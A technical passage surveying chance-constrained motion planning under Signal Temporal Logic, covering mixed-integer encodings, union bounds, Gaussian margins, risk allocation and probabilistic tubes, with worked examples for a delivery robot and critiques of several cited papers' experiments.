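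If zₜ = 0, the robot must be in the bay at time t. If zₜ = 1, it only has to be beyond −5.6 m, which is always true in its corridor. At most 20 of the 21 variables can equal 1, so the robot must be in the bay at least once, and the solver chooses when.

Obstacles work the same way. Each face i of obstacle j gets a variable zᵢⱼ at each time step, and the two conditions

aᵢⱼᵀx + bᵢⱼ − Mzᵢⱼ ≤ 0

Σᵢ zᵢⱼ < Nⱼ

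where Nⱼ is the number of faces, ensure that the robot is on the outer side of at least one face.

M must be large enough to switch a condition off completely, but too large a value is dangerous because solvers usually accept a yes/no variable that is within about 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. With M = 100,000 m, a variable at 10⁻⁵ counts as 0 but still moves the obstacle's face by a metre.

Jha and colleagues describe the big-M step as an equivalence, which is true for known coefficients, but with random ones the result is stricter than the original constraint. The solver fixes the values of z in advance, so one particular face has to separate the robot from the obstacle with high probability, whereas the original constraint allows different faces for different positions of the obstacle. For the thin pole that is equally likely to stand on the robot's left or right, the program has to use one side, so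 the probability drops to 50% and the solver rejects a safe position that C2TL itself can accept.

The encoding also makes negation stricter. The positions that satisfy the logical negation of a chance constraint generally form a non-convex set. The encoding can use the probabilistic negation instead, because it has the same form as any other chance constraint and implies the logical negation at small δ. As a result, the program rules out positions where neither a clear path nor a blocked one is sufficiently probable. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Autonomous Vehicle Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, the 2016 conference version by Jha and Raman, stated that the two negations were equivalent for δ below 0.5. The 2018 paper corrects this to an implication in one direction.

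### The union bound on what remains

Once the solver has fixed z, the constraint at a given moment requires several inequalities to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. There is generally no simple formula for this probability, even for Gaussian coefficients. Jha and colleagues therefore give each inequality its own share εᵢⱼ of the risk level, with the shares adding up to less than δ, and require

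Pr(aᵢⱼᵀx + bᵢⱼ − Mzᵢⱼ ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − εᵢⱼ

for each one separately. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is then below δ. Their basic encoding sets every share to δ/N, where N is the total number of faces, and a later step redistributes the shares unequally.

Dividing the risk equally among all faces is wasteful, because the faces that the big-M formulation switches off also get a share, even though their constraints are almost certain to hold. With four boxes and δ = 0.01, each of the 16 faces gets 0.000625. Only four faces need to be active, one for each box, so the plan uses at most a quarter of the permitted risk.

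The union bound, which adds up the probabilities of violating each constraint, is exact only if the violations are mutually exclusive. Jha and colleagues defend it by saying, incorrectly, that the sum is exact if the constraints are completely independent. The difference hardly matters at small risk levels, because for independent violations whose probabilities add up to δ, the sum exceeds the true probability of any violation by at most δ²/2, or 0.00005 for δ = 0.01.

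The supporting argument, that obstacles usually do not overlap, is an argument that collisions with different obstacles are mutually exclusive, because a point cannot be inside two separate boxes at once. But the encoded failure is being on the wrong side of a chosen line, which extends beyond the box, so a failure can occur without a collision. An error in the robot's estimate of its own position can put it on the wrong side of several such lines at once, and the bound can then be several times too high.

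### A Gaussian chance constraint becomes a margin

Each remaining constraint concerns one quantity, Y = aᵀx + b. For a planned position x, it is Gaussian, with a mean āᵀx + b̄ that depends linearly on x (the bars denote the means of the coefficients) and a standard deviation s(x). Let Φ(v) be the probability that a Gaussian quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below v, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Then

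Pr(Y ≤ 0) = Φ(−(āᵀx + b̄) / s(x))

Setting this to be at least 1 − ε, applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and rearranging gives

āᵀx + b̄ + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) s(x) ≤ 0

The chance constraint is now a deterministic inequality with a margin. The conversion is exact for a Gaussian belief, and ε affects only the coefficient of s(x).

The shape of the constraint depends on s(x), which equals ‖Σ^½x̃‖. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the coefficients, x̃ is the position with an extra entry of 1 to account for b, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The constraint therefore requires the length of a vector that depends linearly on x to be at most another linear expression in x. The pairs (v, r) with ‖v‖ ≤ r form a cone, which gives conic programs their name.

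If only b is uncertain, as with a wall of known direction, s is constant and the constraint is linear. If the wall's direction is also uncertain, the margin grows with distance along the wall. Suppose a robot drives along a wall, and the standard deviation is 0.2 m for the position of the wall's near end and 1° for its direction. For ε = 0.01, the margin at the near end is 0.47 m. Ten metres from the near end, the standard deviation of the wall's position is about √(0.2² + 0.175²) = 0.27 m and the margin is 0.62 m. At twenty metres, the margin is 0.94 m.

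Jha and Raman left s(x) out of this constraint in 2016 and described the result as linear. That formula gives a precise sensor and a poor one the same margin. The 2018 paper has the conic form, so implementations should follow it.

The constraint is convex for ε below 0.5, because Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is then positive and a positive multiple of a length is a convex function. The margin is zero at 0.5 and negative above it, where the acceptable set can have a hole in it. For example, suppose b = 1 and the two entries of a are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ε = 0.6, the constraint reduces to 1 − 0.253‖x‖ ≤ 0, which holds everywhere outside a circle of radius 3.95. Keeping ε below 0.5 hardly restricts users, since few would accept a failure probability above one half. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen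 and colleagues, 2026) requires the same condition for a planner that also decides where to take measurements.

For the delivery robot, Y = x − W, where the wall's position W has a mean of 5.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The constraint becomes x ≤ 5.0 − 0.2 Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

| ε | Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) | Margin | Furthest permitted point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 0.465 m | 4.535 m |
| 0.001 | 3.090 | 0.618 m | 4.382 m |
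| 0.000001 | 4.753 | 0.951 m | 4.05 m |

Making the allowed risk ten thousand times smaller only about doubles the margin, because the Gaussian tail falls so steeply. But the bay begins at 4.4 m, so no plan exists for ε = 0.001 or below. The robot would need a measurement with a standard deviation of at most 0.194 m for ε = 0.001, and at most 0.126 m for ε = 10⁻⁶.

At ε = 0.01, the whole task is now ready for a solver. If the robot starts at 0 m, can move up to half a metre per step and should save energy, the program is

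minimise u₀² + u₁² + … + u₁₉²

subject to

- x₀ = 0, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ and |uₖ| ≤ 0.5
- xₖ ≤ 4.535 for every k
- xₖ ≥ 4.4 − 10zₖ for every k, with each zₖ equal to 0 or 1
- z₀ + z₁ + … + z₂₀ ≤ 20

### Sound but incomplete

Jha and colleagues prove that their encoding is sound, meaning that every solution of the mixed-integer program satisfies the C2TL specification. The proof follows the steps above. If the chosen face separates the robot from the obstacle, then at least one face does. Individual bounds imply a joint bound, and the Gaussian conversion is exact. The 2016 version stated the central implication backwards, from the specification to the program, but its final theorem and the surrounding text relied on the correct direction.

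Soundness here holds only at the time steps of the plan, and only for the belief and linear motion model given to the planner. If a robot moves half a metre per step, two consecutive positions can satisfy the constraints while lying on opposite sides of a partition 20 cm thick. To prevent this, designers have to use short steps or enlarge the obstacles.

The encoding is also incomplete, so the solver can report a feasible task as infeasible. Suppose one chance constraint with δ = 0.01 covers the delivery robot's wall, a distant side wall and two distant boxes. These have ten faces, so each face receives a risk share of 0.001, the robot may advance only to 4.382 m, and the solver finds no plan. Yet a robot that stops at 4.4 m touches the wall with probability 0.13%, well below the permitted 1%, and the distant objects add almost no risk. If the planner counted only the four faces it needs,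 one per object, each share would be 0.0025 and the limit would be 4.44 m, which is enough. An infeasible result is therefore a reason to refine the encoding before relaxing the specification or buying a better sensor.

Han and colleagues describe their encoding as both sound and complete, but their specification differs from the C2TL one. They attach a separate probability to each half-plane and define "outside the obstacle" as "on the outer side of some face with sufficient probability". This specification already contains the stricter requirement, so the union bound and the big-M step add no conservatism relative to it. Their method would still be no less conservative for the robot beside the thin pole.

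### The C2TL experiments

Jha and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three driving tasks from earlier papers, using a desktop-class computer with a 2.9 GHz processor. The first task, from Vitus and Tomlin's *A hybrid method for chance constrained control in uncertain environments* (2012), uses a map with uncertain walls and an uncertain obstacle in the middle. The vehicle is a point that can drive forward or turn, and the cost function penalises control effort and the distance between the vehicle's final position and the destination. The planner sent the vehicle the long way round the obstacle because uncertainty about the walls made the short way too risky.

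Planning took 4.1 seconds with C2TL and 25.2 seconds with Vitus and Tomlin's method. The comparison somewhat favors C2TL because its planner treats the motion as exact, whereas Vitus and Tomlin also allowed for uncertain motion and for sensor noise while driving, using a combination of formulas and random sampling.

To check the risk, Jha and colleagues drew 10,000 versions of the map from the belief and counted how often the planned path hit something. They found no violations at δ = 0.001 and 8 at δ = 0.01, a rate of 0.08%. Both results support the bound. Zero in 10,000 gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.03%, below the permitted 0.1%, and 8 in 10,000 is compatible with true rates from about 0.03% to 0.16%, well below the permitted 1%. The test is somewhat stricter than the predicate-level specification because it counts contact anywhere along the path. At δ = 0.01, the plan used less than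 a tenth of the risk the user allowed, which suggests that a shorter or otherwise better path was available.

In the lane-change task, a car passes a tractor-trailer that may move into its lane. If the car is already ahead, it should accelerate, and if it is still behind, it should brake. If it is alongside, it can do nothing to avoid the trailer. No plan is completely safe, so the car has to limit the time it spends next to the trailer. The specification used the "until" operator to require that either the car stays behind and decelerates until the trailer has changed lanes, or the trailer stays in its lane until the car is ahead and accelerating. It also required the car to keep a safe distance with high probability. The planner took 5.8 seconds, and the violation rate in simulations was 0.0004, below the permitted 0.015.

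In this task, the trailer driver's decision is uncertain, and Jha and colleagues model it as random jumps between modes of behaviour. They do not explain how these jumps become Gaussian coefficients of half-planes, so the result is weaker evidence for the encoding than the map is.

In the third task, overtaking, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and the car has to use the oncoming lane to get past. The car has uncertain estimates of the oncoming traffic's position and speed, and the planner minimizes the time until the car is back in its own lane. With a permitted collision probability of 0.0001, the car sped up and passed the obstacle before the oncoming vehicle arrived. When Jha and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the oncoming speed tenfold, the car slowed down, let the traffic pass and then went round the obstacle.

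The size of the margin explains the change. Suppose the oncoming vehicle's speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and the manoeuvre takes five seconds. The standard deviation of its final position is then 2.5 m, and the margin for a violation probability of 0.0001 is 3.72 × 2.5, or about 9 m. If the standard deviation is ten times larger, the margin is 93 m and the gap in front of the oncoming vehicle is too small. The yes/no variables in this experiment let the solver consider both going first and going second, whereas a method that only adjusts an initial path might never find the other option.

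Jha and colleagues compared their C2TL planner in the two traffic tasks with a random search that estimates the risk of each candidate path by simulation. The random search's run time rose sharply as the permitted probability of violation, ε, fell, because it needed more simulation runs. The C2TL planner's run time hardly changed, because a smaller ε only changes one number in the margin. When both methods had the same computing time for the lane change, the random search failed to meet the smaller risk bounds. For bounds of one in a million and lower, Jha and colleagues found no violations of the specification by the C2TL plans, and they concluded that their method always satisfies it.

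Simulation can support that conclusion only with a very large number of runs, and the paper does not report how many it used for these bounds. At one failure in a million, 10,000 runs would produce 0.01 failures on average. A plan with a failure rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times too high, would still have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 runs without a failure. Even three million runs without a failure, the number required by the rule of three, would only confirm that the program computes correctly, because the simulated obstacles come from the same Gaussian belief that the planner used. At this level, the support for the bound comes from the soundness proof, which assumes that the Gaussian shape is right almost five standard deviations from the mean.

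The 2016 and 2018 versions report identical planning times and violation counts for the map and the lane change, although the constraint changed from linear to conic. It is therefore unclear which form produced these numbers.

### What the yes/no variables cost

Each yes/no variable can double the number of combinations, and planning with STL is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every problem. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination. They first let every yes/no variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a convex problem whose minimum is a lower limit on the objective value of any real plan. They then fix one variable to 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and solve both cases the same way. If the lower limit in one case exceeds the objective value of a plan they already have, they discard all combinations in that case.

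This works well only if the lower limits are close to the true minimums, and the big-M device often makes them too low. In the delivery robot's program, the relaxed variables can all equal 20/21, which satisfies the condition on their sum and requires the robot only to be beyond −5.1 m. The robot can then stay at 0 m and use no energy, so the lower limit is zero and doesn't help the solver rule out any plans.

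Before C2TL, Blackmore and colleagues used branch and bound to plan chance-constrained paths around obstacles. They also had a faster variant that returns a nearly optimal plan and a guaranteed bound on how far it is from the optimum. Ono, Blackmore and Williams (2010), in *Chance constrained finite horizon optimal control with nonconvex constraints*, found branch and bound too slow for practical use. They computed better lower bounds from a simpler problem with fixed risk shares, which typically made the search 10 to 20 times faster.

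The number of variables grows with the length of the plan and the number of obstacles. In the C2TL encoding, ten boxes with four faces each need 10 × 4 × 50 = 2,000 variables over 50 time steps for the faces alone. Sadraddini and Belta (2015) used one variable per predicate and time step in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, and concluded that real-time use was limited to small systems.

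Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, reduced the number of binary variables the encoding needs. "And" and "always" need only ordinary inequalities, because every condition has to hold. "Or" and "eventually" require the solver to pick one of n alternatives. Writing the number of the chosen alternative in binary takes about log₂(n + 1) variables instead of n. For "always a and eventually b" over 50 steps, the count falls from 100 to 6.

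This encoding was compared with the standard one on four tasks without uncertainty, for a simulated robot in a 15 m by 15 m area.

| Task | Steps | Yes/no variables, standard | Yes/no variables, Kurtz and Lin | Time, standard | Time, Kurtz and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 25 | 1,216 | 89 | 0.66 s | 0.58 s |
| | 50 | 2,616 | 166 | 749 s | 13.3 s |
| Narrow passages between four obstacles | 25 | 624 | 318 | 2.3 s | 5.9 s |
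| | 50 | 1,124 | 619 | 169 s | 158 s |
| One target from each of five groups | 25 | 1,144 | 441 | 3.4 s | 16.8 s |
| | 50 | 2,244 | 846 | over 7,500 s | 2,666 s |
| Collect keys before passing doors | 25 | 3,432 | 2,355 | 8.5 s | 8.8 s |
| | 50 | 11,832 | 8,433 | over 7,500 s | 1,392 s |

Doubling the number of steps can make solving take a hundred times as long or more. The new encoding is faster on all four tasks at 50 steps, but slower on three of them at 25. Kurtz and Lin suspect that the additional variables in the standard encoding help the solver's automatic simplifications work well. When they switched these simplifications off for the short narrow-passage task, the standard encoding took over an hour and the new one about a minute. The number of variables is thus only a rough guide to run time. For example, the key task, with 8,433 variables, took half as long as the target task,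 with 846.

Encoding choices in binary digits saves many variables when there are many alternatives, as with "eventually" over a long period, but very few when there are four, which limits its benefit for robots among obstacles. In the narrow-passages problem with 50 steps, the goal accounts for only seven of the 619 variables. The other 612 come from the obstacles, since each of the four obstacles needs three variables at each of 51 moments to choose one of its four faces. Chance constraints leave these counts unchanged but make each convex subproblem somewhat harder, because a conic constraint replaces a linear one.

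Recent papers use different encodings. *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (2026) still uses one yes/no variable per predicate, robot and time step. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) uses none for its version of "always" and one per time step for its version of "eventually". Tumova and colleagues point to graphs of convex sets, in which the planner divides free space into convex regions and looks for a shortest path through them. The relaxed problem is then usually close to the original, so the solver has much less to search.

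Han and colleagues report current run times for a planner with Gaussian risk constraints, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a laptop. In one task, the robot had to avoid two obstacles and reach one of two goals within 15 steps. The solver found a valid plan after 2.1 seconds and needed 83 seconds to prove that it had the best one. In the other task, which had 35 steps and no obstacles, these times were 1.9 and 5.6 seconds. Obstacles again appear to increase solving time more than extra time steps do, although the first task also had two separate lights near which the robot could measure well, and each light added a choice. These times are not comparable with the 4.1 seconds for the C2TL map, because this planner also works out how each movement changes the robot's future measurements. They do suggest that the solver can find a usable plan within seconds on small problems, but can take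 more than a minute to prove that a plan is optimal.

Another approach removes the yes/no variables. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, list the sets of conditions that would each be sufficient for the task, such as "robot 1 at charger 2 at step 5 and at goal 3 at step 14". They rank these sets by how nearly a rough initial trajectory satisfies them. They then solve an ordinary smooth optimisation problem for each set in turn until one succeeds. A poor ranking makes the search slower but doesn't remove any set from it.

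They tested the method on teams of wheeled robots that had to charge, reach goals and stay apart over 20 steps. With three robots, the method took 17 seconds, while a mixed-integer solver took 132 seconds on average. With eight, the method took 135 seconds, and the mixed-integer solver found a plan within 10,000 seconds in only one of ten attempts. When they randomly shifted the eight robots' starting points and goals, the first set of conditions failed in five of ten cases, but the search never needed more than six sets or 223 seconds.

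This method's completeness depends on the smooth solver, which may miss a solution that the set of conditions allows. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues also assume exact knowledge of the robots' positions and the map. A Gaussian chance constraint on a half-plane is again a single inequality, smooth wherever its standard deviation is positive. The same search should therefore accept it, but their experiments do not include one.

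## How is the failure probability of a whole mission bounded?

Risk allocation divides a mission's risk level δ into shares ε, which the solver uses for individual constraints. If a mission succeeds whenever every condition on a list holds, the union bound caps its failure probability at the sum of the shares. For "eventually", the planner can pick in advance one moment at which the condition must hold, and only that moment needs a share. Every division that adds up to δ gives the same mission-level guarantee, but some leave the robot much more room to move than others.

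### Twenty shares for one wall

The delivery robot has δ = 0.01 and 20 time steps. Dividing δ equally gives each step ε = 0.0005, which requires a margin of 3.29 standard deviations, or 0.658 m. The robot then has to stop at 4.342 m, about 6 cm short of the bay, so the solver finds no plan.

Most of that risk goes to steps that do not need it. Suppose the robot drives for 15 steps and then stands in the bay for five while someone unloads it. Even at 4.0 m, the probability that the wall is nearer than the robot is only about 3 in 10 million, so the driving steps need almost no risk. The last five steps can then have nearly 0.002 each, which lets the robot advance to 4.42 m, inside the bay.

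| How the planner counts the risk | Share | Furthest permitted point |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over 20 steps | 0.0005 per step | 4.342 m |
| Almost entirely on the last five steps | 0.002 per step | 4.424 m |
| Once, for the position of the wall | 0.01 for the mission | 4.535 m |

The last row is exact because all 20 steps rely on a single estimate of a stationary wall. At 4.424 m the true risk is 0.2%, so even the better allocation uses only a fifth of the permitted risk.

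Counting by time step also distorts the plan. At 4.4 m, the wall is nearer than the robot with probability 0.135%. The union bound adds this probability for every step in the bay, so a risk limit of 1% allows only seven steps. If unloading takes eight, the planner reports that the task is infeasible, even though the risk to a stationary robot stays at 0.135% however long it stands there. The planner can also lower the bound by delaying arrival until the last moment, which makes the mission no safer.

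Errors from a miscalibrated camera, a shifted map or one bad measurement persist in the same way. The planner should count each of these sources once, however long the robot is exposed to it.

### Counting obstacles instead of time steps

*Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) bounds the probability of collision over a robot's lifetime for static obstacles with Gaussian faces. An ε-shadow of an obstacle is a region that contains the entire obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. If the space the robot sweeps through during its lifetime touches none of the shadows, the probability that it ever hits an obstacle is at most the sum of the obstacles' ε values. This bound does not depend on the length of the trajectory. For the delivery robot, everything beyond 4.535 m is a 0.01-shadow of the wall, so the robot can move around in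 front of the shadow indefinitely with at most a 0.01 probability of ever hitting the wall.

A shadow has to contain the whole obstacle, which is a stronger requirement than covering the points that are individually likely to be inside it. The difference shows when a robot drives along a wall whose position and direction are both uncertain, because the error varies from one end to the other. A shadow takes a set of plausible walls with total probability 1 − ε and covers everything that any of them would occupy. For two uncertain Gaussian coefficients and ε = 0.01, this requires a margin of 3.03 standard deviations at every point along the wall, compared with 2.33 for a single point. If the standard deviation at the near end is 0.2 m, the margin there grows from 0.47 m to 0.61 m. Splitting ε equally over fifty time steps instead would require 0.71 m, and more steps would require a larger margin.

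The union bound still applies, but it now sums over faces and obstacles. Axelrod and colleagues show that this bound is only slightly loose if the obstacles' errors are independent and failures are rare. They also avoid dividing the risk equally among obstacles. For a given trajectory, their algorithm enlarges each obstacle's shadow until it almost touches the robot's path, which gives the smallest ε for that obstacle. A distant box therefore has a very large shadow and adds almost no risk. The algorithm finds each ε by repeated halving, so its run time grows only with log(1/ε), whereas the computation needed to estimate a collision probability by random simulation grows with 1/ε. For one trajectory in the paper, the algorithm certifies a collision probability below 0.26%.

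This procedure checks a trajectory but does not generate one. *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (2020) uses shadows while optimising the trajectory. It restricts the uncertainty to the obstacle's position, which keeps the shadows of convex obstacles convex. It also computes how the risk bound changes as the robot moves, so an optimiser can adjust the path to lower the risk.

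### Moving risk to where the plan needs it

Wind and wheel slip produce new errors at every step, and different obstacles usually have different errors, so planners still need to divide the risk. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) treats risk as a resource with a fixed total. An upper stage chooses each constraint's share of the risk, and a lower stage computes the best plan for those shares, with each constraint tightened by its margin.

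For a linear system with Gaussian noise, convex state constraints, a convex cost and δ of at most 0.5, the upper stage is a convex problem. Given two allocations and the best plan for each, the average of the two plans obeys the motion equation because that equation is linear, and it satisfies the margins of the averaged allocation because the margin is a convex function of the share. Its cost is at most the average of the two plans' costs, and the best plan for the averaged allocation has a cost no higher than that.

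Standard methods for such problems have to work out how the cost responds to every share, which is laborious because the cost function has kinks. Ono and Williams use a simpler fact. A larger share means a smaller margin, so it can only add to the plans that the robot may choose from, and the best cost cannot rise. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every constraint an equal share and compute the best plan.
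2. For each constraint that this plan satisfies with room to spare, calculate the probability of violating it, and lower its share towards that figure.
3. Divide the risk this frees among the constraints that hold the plan back.
4. Compute the best plan again, and repeat until all constraints hold the plan back or none does.

The second step leaves the old plan optimal, because it tightens only constraints that did not affect the plan. The third step only loosens constraints. The cost therefore never rises from one round to the next, and the total risk never exceeds δ. The algorithm may still stop before it reaches an optimum. If no constraint affects the plan, the allocation is optimal, but Ono and Williams note that it is not guaranteed to be optimal if every constraint does.

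The algorithm also needs a first plan to improve, and the delivery robot has none when the risk is shared equally among the steps. One remedy is to replace the hard requirement of reaching the bay with a penalty for stopping short of it. The first plan then ends at 4.342 m. If each round frees half of the unused risk, the first round takes 0.00025 from each of the 15 driving steps and raises the share of each of the last five steps to 0.00125, so the robot can advance to 4.395 m. After the second round, it can reach 4.411 m and make the delivery.

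*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal and iterative risk allocation for motion under random disturbances. With a permitted failure probability of 0.03, equal shares produced a true failure probability far below that limit, while iterative allocation came very close to it. Reallocation cannot come as close for the static wall, because the remaining gap there comes from counting the same error several times.

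### Why obstacles lead to a local optimum

Jha and colleagues adapted the idea to C2TL. Their version halves the gap between the share and the risk used, and stops when a round improves the objective by less than 1%. In a map with obstacles and a total risk of 0.01, the path became 6% shorter and came closer to the obstacles after four rounds, which took 119 seconds. If the total covers all time steps, the union bound also guarantees at least a 99% probability of avoiding collisions over the whole mission, which is more than a C2TL formula requires. The result comes from a single map, and the paper does not give the true collision rate before and after. Implementations should follow the paper's text rather than its pseudocode, which subtracts the freed risk instead of adding it and uses a convergence test that cannot detect a small improvement.

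Obstacles make the problem non-convex. Jha and colleagues first plan with equal shares of risk, then reallocate the risk while keeping the yes/no variables from that plan fixed. These variables determine the side on which the robot passes each obstacle, so the final path is at best optimal among those that pass every obstacle on the side chosen in the first round.

Reallocating risk after planning with equal shares can miss a shorter route, such as a gap between two pillars. Suppose the robot would have 0.6 m of clearance to each pillar, the standard deviation is 0.2 m on either side, and the mission has 20 steps with δ = 0.01. Equal shares for two pillars at 20 steps are 0.00025 each and require a margin of 0.70 m, so the first plan takes a detour. But the robot would spend only two steps in the gap. If nearly all the risk were assigned to the two pillars at those steps, each share would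 be about 0.0025 and the margin 0.56 m, so the robot would fit. Reallocation improves the detour but doesn't change the route to go through the gap. To find that route, a planner has to choose the side on which to pass each obstacle at the same time as the risk shares, as in the branch-and-bound search of Ono, Blackmore and Williams, which takes longer to run.

Even without obstacles, the broader claim of convexity has limits. *Iterative Risk Allocation* proves convexity for linear systems with Gaussian noise, but the technical report *Two-stage Optimization Approach to Robust Model Predictive Control* describes the upper stage as non-convex and hard to solve in general.

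### One tube around the whole path

Another approach is to bound how far the robot will stray from its planned path at any time during the mission, and then make the plan safe against every deviation within that bound. The risk then does not have to be divided among the parts of the formula. Liqian Ma, Zishun Liu, Glen Chou and Yongxin Chen developed this approach for continuous time and nonlinear robots in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (May 2026).

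Let x be the nominal path, which the robot would follow without noise, and X the actual one. A probabilistic tube is a radius r for each time t such that

Pr(‖Xₜ − xₜ‖ ≤ rₜ for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

Because "for all t" is inside the probability, the statement covers the whole mission. The planner then shrinks every predicate by the radius r, which is called predicate erosion. A position satisfies the eroded predicate only if every point within distance r satisfies the original one. This makes goal regions smaller and obstacles larger. The logical and temporal operators do not change, and an ordinary deterministic planner searches for a nominal path that satisfies the eroded formula.

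To prove that this suffices, consider any run in which the robot stays inside the tube. The claim is that whenever the nominal path satisfies an eroded formula at time t, the actual path satisfies the original formula at t. The proof starts with the predicates and builds up:

- For a single predicate, the claim is the definition of erosion.
- For "φ and ψ", the nominal path satisfies both eroded parts, so the actual path satisfies both original parts. For "φ or ψ", it satisfies at least one, and the same one holds for the actual path.
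- For "always φ", the argument applies at every moment in the interval. For "eventually φ", it applies at the moment when the nominal path succeeds.
- For "φ until ψ", it applies to ψ at the moment when ψ comes true on the nominal path, and to φ at every moment before.

Any formula is built from finitely many such steps, so the claim holds for the whole specification. The robot stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ, so the mission succeeds with at least that probability.

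The proof leaves out "not" because eroding a predicate and then negating it would loosen the constraint instead of tightening it. For example, shrinking "inside the obstacle" and then negating it would allow the robot closer to the obstacle. The planner first has to rewrite the formula so that "outside the obstacle" is its own predicate.

Erosion resembles the robustness theorem of Fainekos and Pappas, with a probability attached to the size of the error. The number of predicates in the formula doesn't affect the radius, since all of them rely on the same event. The method is still conservative when the formula allows alternatives, because the nominal path must commit to one goal and one time that work for every deviation in the tube, even if a robot that drifted left would do better with a different goal.

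### Why the union bound fails in continuous time

Any time interval contains infinitely many moments. If each gets the same positive share of the allowed failure probability δ, the sum is infinite, and if each share is zero, the Gaussian margin is infinite. A planner can check a finite number of moments instead, but checking more often requires larger margins. For δ = 0.001, equal shares give a margin of 3.72 standard deviations with 10 checks and 4.75 with 1,000, even though the robot's motion is the same. The margin grows because the robot's position hardly changes between closely spaced checks, so the sum counts nearly the same failure repeatedly.

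A bound for all moments at once comes from a martingale argument. Consider an error e in one direction that starts at zero and grows through random pushes alone, with a standard deviation of σ√t after time t. For any λ > 0, the quantity

exp(λeₜ − λ²σ²t/2)

starts at 1, is never negative and keeps an expected value of 1. Such a quantity has a probability of at most 1/K of ever reaching the level K. If the error reaches r at some time before T, the quantity reaches at least exp(λr − λ²σ²T/2), so

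Pr(e reaches r before T) ≤ exp(−λr + λ²σ²T/2)

The right-hand side is smallest for λ = r/(σ²T), where it equals exp(−r²/(2σ²T)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives

r = σ√T √(2 log(1/δ))

The formula for the radius does not include the number of time steps. At δ = 0.001, the radius is 3.72 times the final standard deviation, compared with 3.09 for a bound on the final time alone. The radius is proportional to the square root of log(1/δ) because the exponent in the probability bound contains the radius squared. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore doubles log(1/δ) but increases the radius by only 41%.

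Without correction, the tube still widens as the mission gets longer. Ma and colleagues therefore add a feedback controller that steers the robot back towards the nominal path. They require the controlled motion to be contracting, meaning that without noise any two paths would converge exponentially. The radius then nearly levels off. To get a tight bound for long missions, they cut the mission into short intervals, apply a martingale bound within each, and combine the intervals with a union bound. The intervals are finite in number and do not depend on the planner's time steps. The final radius grows with √log(T/δ), so it increases very little for longer missions.

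For example, a robot moving in the plane might have noise that would spread an uncorrected error by 2 cm in the first second, and a controller that shrinks deviations at a rate of 1 per second. For an eight-second mission, their formula with intervals of 0.1 s gives a radius of about 12 cm at δ = 0.001 and about 14 cm at δ = 10⁻⁶.

The radius depends on the controller, which depends on the nominal path, which in turn depends on the radius. To handle this circularity, Ma and colleagues either alternate between planning and controller design until the planned radius is large enough, or fix the contraction rate in advance and accept a somewhat larger tube.

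### The May 2026 experiments

Ma and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems with δ = 0.001 and 10,000 runs per task. A point mass had to visit three regions in order within eight seconds while avoiding a rectangle. A car and a quadrotor had to reach a goal among several obstacles, and a planar aircraft had to pass one region before entering another. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the complete specification.

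| Method | Point mass | Car | Planar aircraft | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same planner and feedback, no margins | 0.2% | 2.6% | 34.6% | 50.0% |
| Deterministic replanning at every step | 21.8% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 77.6% |
| Tube and eroded predicates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the permitted risk, each task would have produced about ten failures. There were none in 10,000 runs, which by the rule of three supports a failure probability below 0.03%, so the bound held comfortably. The two poor results arose because an optimal plan without margins saves effort by passing very close to obstacles and stopping at the edges of goal regions, where a small push in the wrong direction violates the specification. Replanning from the latest position corrects for earlier pushes, but the new plans still lead to the edges.

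These comparisons make a good case for having margins, but they don't test this way of computing them against others, because neither competitor had margins. The paper also compares the tube with two earlier ways of computing margins, on a linear point mass. One adds up bounded disturbances into a tube at discrete steps, and the other splits the risk over the formula, as Farahani and colleagues proposed. The margins from both methods grew as the time steps became finer, but the new tube's radius did not. Part of the advantage over the second method comes from how Ma and colleagues applied it. They computed its margins for a fixed sequence of inputs without feedback, so errors accumulated, and they split the risk equally instead of optimising the shares.

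They then tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The planner modelled the robot as a point with a heading, a forward speed and a turning rate. It treated the difference between this model and the walking robot as noise, whose size was estimated from simulated walking. On each of two tasks, all 5,000 simulated runs and all 50 runs on the real robot succeeded. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the hardware trials show that the method works on a real robot but are too few to test the 0.1% figure.

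The theorem does not fully cover what the program does. The tube covers all moments, but the program checks the nominal path against the formula only every 0.05 or 0.1 seconds. Safaoui and colleagues close the same gap in their predicate-level method by further tightening each constraint by the largest possible rate of change times the time step. For a position that changes by at most 1 m/s and a check every 0.1 seconds, that adds 10 cm. The theorem for the tube also assumes contraction, which the controller design establishes only from a linear approximation around the nominal path. Finally, the program limits the planned inputs but not the corrections that feedback adds, and a motor near its limit might be unable to deliver those corrections.

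### Adding perception error to the tube

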